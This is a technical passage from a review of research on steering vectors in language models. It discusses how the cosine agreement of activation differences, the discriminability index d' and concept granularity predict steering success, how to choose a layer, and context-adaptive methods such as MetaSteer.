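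The share of questions with reversals ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six most steerable datasets, the logit difference rose by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the prompt type, and fell on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions. In the six least steerable datasets, it fell on about half of the questions.

Directional agreement is the mean cosine between the differences and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The extended study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports statistically significant rank correlations between agreement and both outcomes. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance at the 5% level, so a significant correlation isn't necessarily a strong one.

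The correlation with effect size partly follows from the method. When the differences vary in direction, they partly cancel in the average, which makes the steering vector shorter. At $\lambda = 1$, a shorter vector shifts the activations less, even if its direction is just as good. The lengths reported in the previous section imply that steering shifted activations less than half as much on the hardest datasets as on the easiest. Scaling all the vectors to the same length before testing would remove this disparity.

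The correlation with reversals is better evidence because, for small pushes, halving the length of the steering vector halves every effect but reverses none. If the differences disagreed only because of irrelevant noise, there would be no obvious reason for low-agreement datasets to have more reversals. Sampling error in the steering vector is also unlikely to explain the extra reversals, since even with $c = 0.06$, an average of 250 differences should have a cosine of about 0.97 with the average over unlimited data.

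Higher agreement went with better steering across datasets when the prompt format stayed the same, but not across prompt formats. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more, but no prompt type steered clearly better than the others. One possible reason is the shared nuisance discussed earlier, since an instruction adds the same change of wording to every difference. The test may also have favoured the plain format, because every test question used it.

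The steering effects of many pairs of prompt types also had a correlation above 0.8 across datasets, even though their vectors often pointed in quite different directions. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. A dataset's score may therefore indicate how reliable steering will be overall, but not on which questions its effect will reverse.

### The discriminability index

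Braun and colleagues also tested a predictor that doesn't depend on how the activations are paired. They projected the training activations onto the line through the averages of the two classes. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean positions of the classes on this line, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances, the discriminability index is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}.$$

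$d'$ is the distance between the classes in units of their spread. If both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold halfway between them classifies 84% of activations correctly at $d' = 2$ and 99% at $d' = 5$.

The cosine can be at its maximum while the index $d'$ is low. Suppose two inputs without the behaviour lie at $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$, and the matching inputs with the behaviour lie at $(1,0)$ and $(11,0)$. Both differences are $(1,0)$, so their cosine is 1, but $d'$ is only 0.2 because the inputs within each group are 10 apart and the behaviour moves each one by only 1.

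Suppose the inputs without the behaviour lie at $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$, and their partners at $(1,-3)$ and $(1,3)$. The differences are $(1,-6)$ and $(1,6)$, with a cosine of −0.95, but $d'$ is infinite because neither class has any spread along the steering vector $(1,0)$. Swapping the partners raises the cosine to 1 and leaves $d'$ and the steering vector unchanged. Steering depends only on the vector, so the change in the cosine can't reflect any change in how well steering works, which is an argument for $d'$.

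The index is itself biased when computed on the examples that defined the vector. For two random samples of $n$ activations each from the same distribution, $d'$ is about $\sqrt{2P/n}$, where $P$ is the participation ratio of the activations' covariance matrix. With $n = 300$, $d'$ is about 0.6 for $P = 50$, but 5.2 if the activations vary equally in 4,096 dimensions. Shuffling the class labels gives the right baseline for real data.

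Across the 36 datasets, $d'$ correlated significantly with effect size, the share of reversals and directional agreement. Because $d'$ and directional agreement overlap, it is hard to tell which one matters. If their correlation were 0.9, the uncertainty in each one's separate contribution would be 2.3 times as large as if they were unrelated. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) addresses this problem for sparse autoencoder features. It uses three measures taken before steering to predict how strongly one has to push each feature, then leaves out one measure at a time to see what it contributes.

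The thesis also notes that correlations can't show that agreement or separation causes good steering. Both may result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour.

### Choosing a layer

Braun and colleagues fixed the layer at 13 in advance, so a dataset could look unsteerable just because that layer didn't suit it. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that this is common. They argue that a useful single direction often exists, but finding the right layer and strength takes a long search.

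One study tested 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, in three language models. For each concept, it combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer. The score was the mean pairwise cosine similarity of these differences at the last token before the response. Steering was much more likely to work at layers with high scores, and the best layers differed between concepts.

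To see whether this saves work, they ran automatic searches of 50 trials each over layers and steering strengths, with another language model rating the steered text. When they restricted the search to the 15 layers with the highest scores, the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the run's best result fell from 13.7 to 8.2, a reduction they report as 39.8%. The best result changed by only 0.16 points on a 100-point scale.

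Searching only 15 layers takes less work however they are chosen, so 15 random layers might have produced some of the saving. But a random choice would often exclude the good layers, and the nearly unchanged best result suggests that choosing layers by score usually kept them. The restriction noticeably worsened steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. These failures occurred mainly where scores taken before the response ranked the layers differently from scores averaged over the response. Robertson and colleagues built the steering vectors from response averages. Researchers can detect this mismatch before steering and then search more layers.

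In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used $d'$ for the same purpose. They steered Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B towards five behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. A full search over 22 layers and five steering strengths took 110 runs per behaviour. Testing only the layer with the highest $d'$ took 5 runs, and testing the top three layers took 15.

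They repeated the experiment with free-text responses, using three ways of collecting the training activations. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shortcut achieved.

| Test | Training activations | Top layer only | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text | Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text | Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
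| Free text | Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some failures don't show up in the medians. For hallucination in Llama, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.66 with the top three layers, but to 0.80 with the best layer. The test sets were also small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts, so a 0.04 gap in multiple-choice accuracy is a difference of two questions.

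Hundia and colleagues compared their shortcuts with the full search, but not with a fixed middle layer. A fixed layer would be a strong baseline, because Tan and colleagues found that nearly the same layer was best for many datasets. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) takes a simpler approach and steers at every layer whose vector classifies the training data with an F1 score (a measure of classification quality) above 0.7. No study has compared the cosine and $d'$ as ways of choosing layers on the same models and behaviours.

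Searching across layers and steering strengths can change whether a behaviour appears steerable. Tan and colleagues found that the preference for immediate rewards was among the less steerable behaviours, with responses to steering falling into two separate clusters. Hundia and colleagues used steering to raise the share of Gemma's test answers showing this preference from 24% to 98%. They used a newer model and multipliers of up to 10, which could also explain the difference. But a poor result at one layer and one strength is weak evidence that a behaviour has no usable direction.

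### Predicting single cases

Hundia and colleagues also tested whether an activation's position on the line between the class averages shows that steering worked on that input. They had the steered model answer each question, then ran the unsteered model on the question and answer together and recorded the activation. If the activation fell on the positive side of the midpoint, they predicted that the answer showed the behaviour. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing.

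On multiple-choice questions, the coefficient was 0.92 to 1.00 for the three behaviours with high $d'$ (roughly 5 to 10). For survival instinct and sycophancy, where $d'$ was between 1.7 and 2.5, it ranged from −0.07 to 0.30. That is worse than expected from $d'$ alone, since normally distributed classes with $d' = 2$ would allow 84% accuracy. The classes may have been less separated on new answers than on the training data.

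This test detects success after the model has answered, so it can't predict which inputs will respond to steering. In the multiple-choice setting, it uses an activation to check whether the letter just given matches the behaviour, which is nearly what $d'$ measures on the training data. A behaviour can also be easy to detect but harder to steer. Hallucination was one of the behaviours detected almost perfectly, yet choosing layers by $d'$ fell furthest short for it.

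In free text, the same method gave inconsistent results across behaviours, models and ways of collecting activations. An earlier version of the work, *Predictable Steering* by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, had tested it only on multiple-choice questions in one model, where it seemed reliable for behaviours with high $d'$. A multiple-choice answer has one position to read and two possible outcomes, but in a paragraph a behaviour can appear in one sentence and be absent from the next.

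### Disagreement within and between questions

The mean cosine was less useful to Robertson and colleagues for comparing concepts than for comparing layers. Concepts with similarly high scores could differ greatly in how well steering eventually worked. They therefore split the score into two parts. Let $\gamma$ be the mean cosine between differences that share a question but come from different prompt pairs, and $\kappa$ the mean cosine between differences from different questions. With five prompt pairs and 100 questions, only 0.8% of all pairs share a question, so

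$$c = 0.008\,\gamma + 0.992\,\kappa.$$

They call the ratio $\gamma/c$ the granularity of the concept. Suppose two concepts both have $\kappa = 0.4$, but $\gamma$ is 0.4 for one and 0.8 for the other. Their scores are almost the same, 0.400 and 0.403, but their granularities are 1 and 2. For the first concept, the directions from two prompts differ as much on the same question as on different questions, which suggests noise from the prompts. For the second, the prompts give mostly similar directions on each question, but the direction changes from question to question.

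The inverse of the granularity corresponds to the noise-corrected score $k$ from the previous section, with different prompt pairs as the repeated measurements.

Higher granularity was correlated with a lower best result ($r = -0.46$) and with needing more trials to get close to that result ($r = 0.44$). Each correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The reported p-values are below 0.001, as expected for correlations of this size across 60 cases, but the cases are the same 20 concepts tested in three models. If steerability is mostly a property of the concept, as Tan and colleagues found for datasets, the evidence is closer to that from 20 independent cases, where a correlation of 0.46 would be only just significant.

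The score is also linked to the best steering result found, which limits the claim that a useful direction usually exists but is hard to find. Even a long search tended to end with weaker steering for high-granularity concepts than for low-granularity ones. Removing inconsistent prompts, or scaling the differences to equal length before averaging, helped mainly with low-granularity concepts.

### Steering that adapts to the context

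A low score predicts poor steering only for methods that add one fixed vector. In the earlier case where half the inputs need $v$ and half need $-v$, a method that can tell which sign each input needs can still steer all of them.

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) train such a method. It uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses for many concepts to learn small changes to the matrices that control attention. These changes stay fixed after training, but their effect on an activation depends on the surrounding text. They compared MetaSteer with the strongest published method on each of three free-text benchmarks, using six models, and it had the higher overall score in 15 of 18 comparisons. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards given concepts, it scored 1.62 out of 2 with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.97 for prompting, the reference method there.

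These results show that adaptive steering can work well, but they don't show that it works because the concepts lack a single direction. MetaSteer also differs from contrastive activation addition in its training data, where it acts and how many parameters it learns. Testing this explanation would require comparing the two methods concept by concept to see whether MetaSteer's advantage grows as the alignment score falls.

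For each concept, Jafari and colleagues average the activation shifts that MetaSteer causes over many inputs, then take the cosine between this average and the contrastive steering vector. The cosine varies between concepts. They caution that a low cosine doesn't rule out some other fixed direction. A high cosine wouldn't show that the shifts are constant either, because averaging hides how much they vary. The mean pairwise cosine of MetaSteer's shifts across inputs would measure that variation directly. If it were close to 1 for a concept, a single vector could reproduce the direction of nearly all the shifts, and MetaSteer would gain little from changing direction with the context for that concept.
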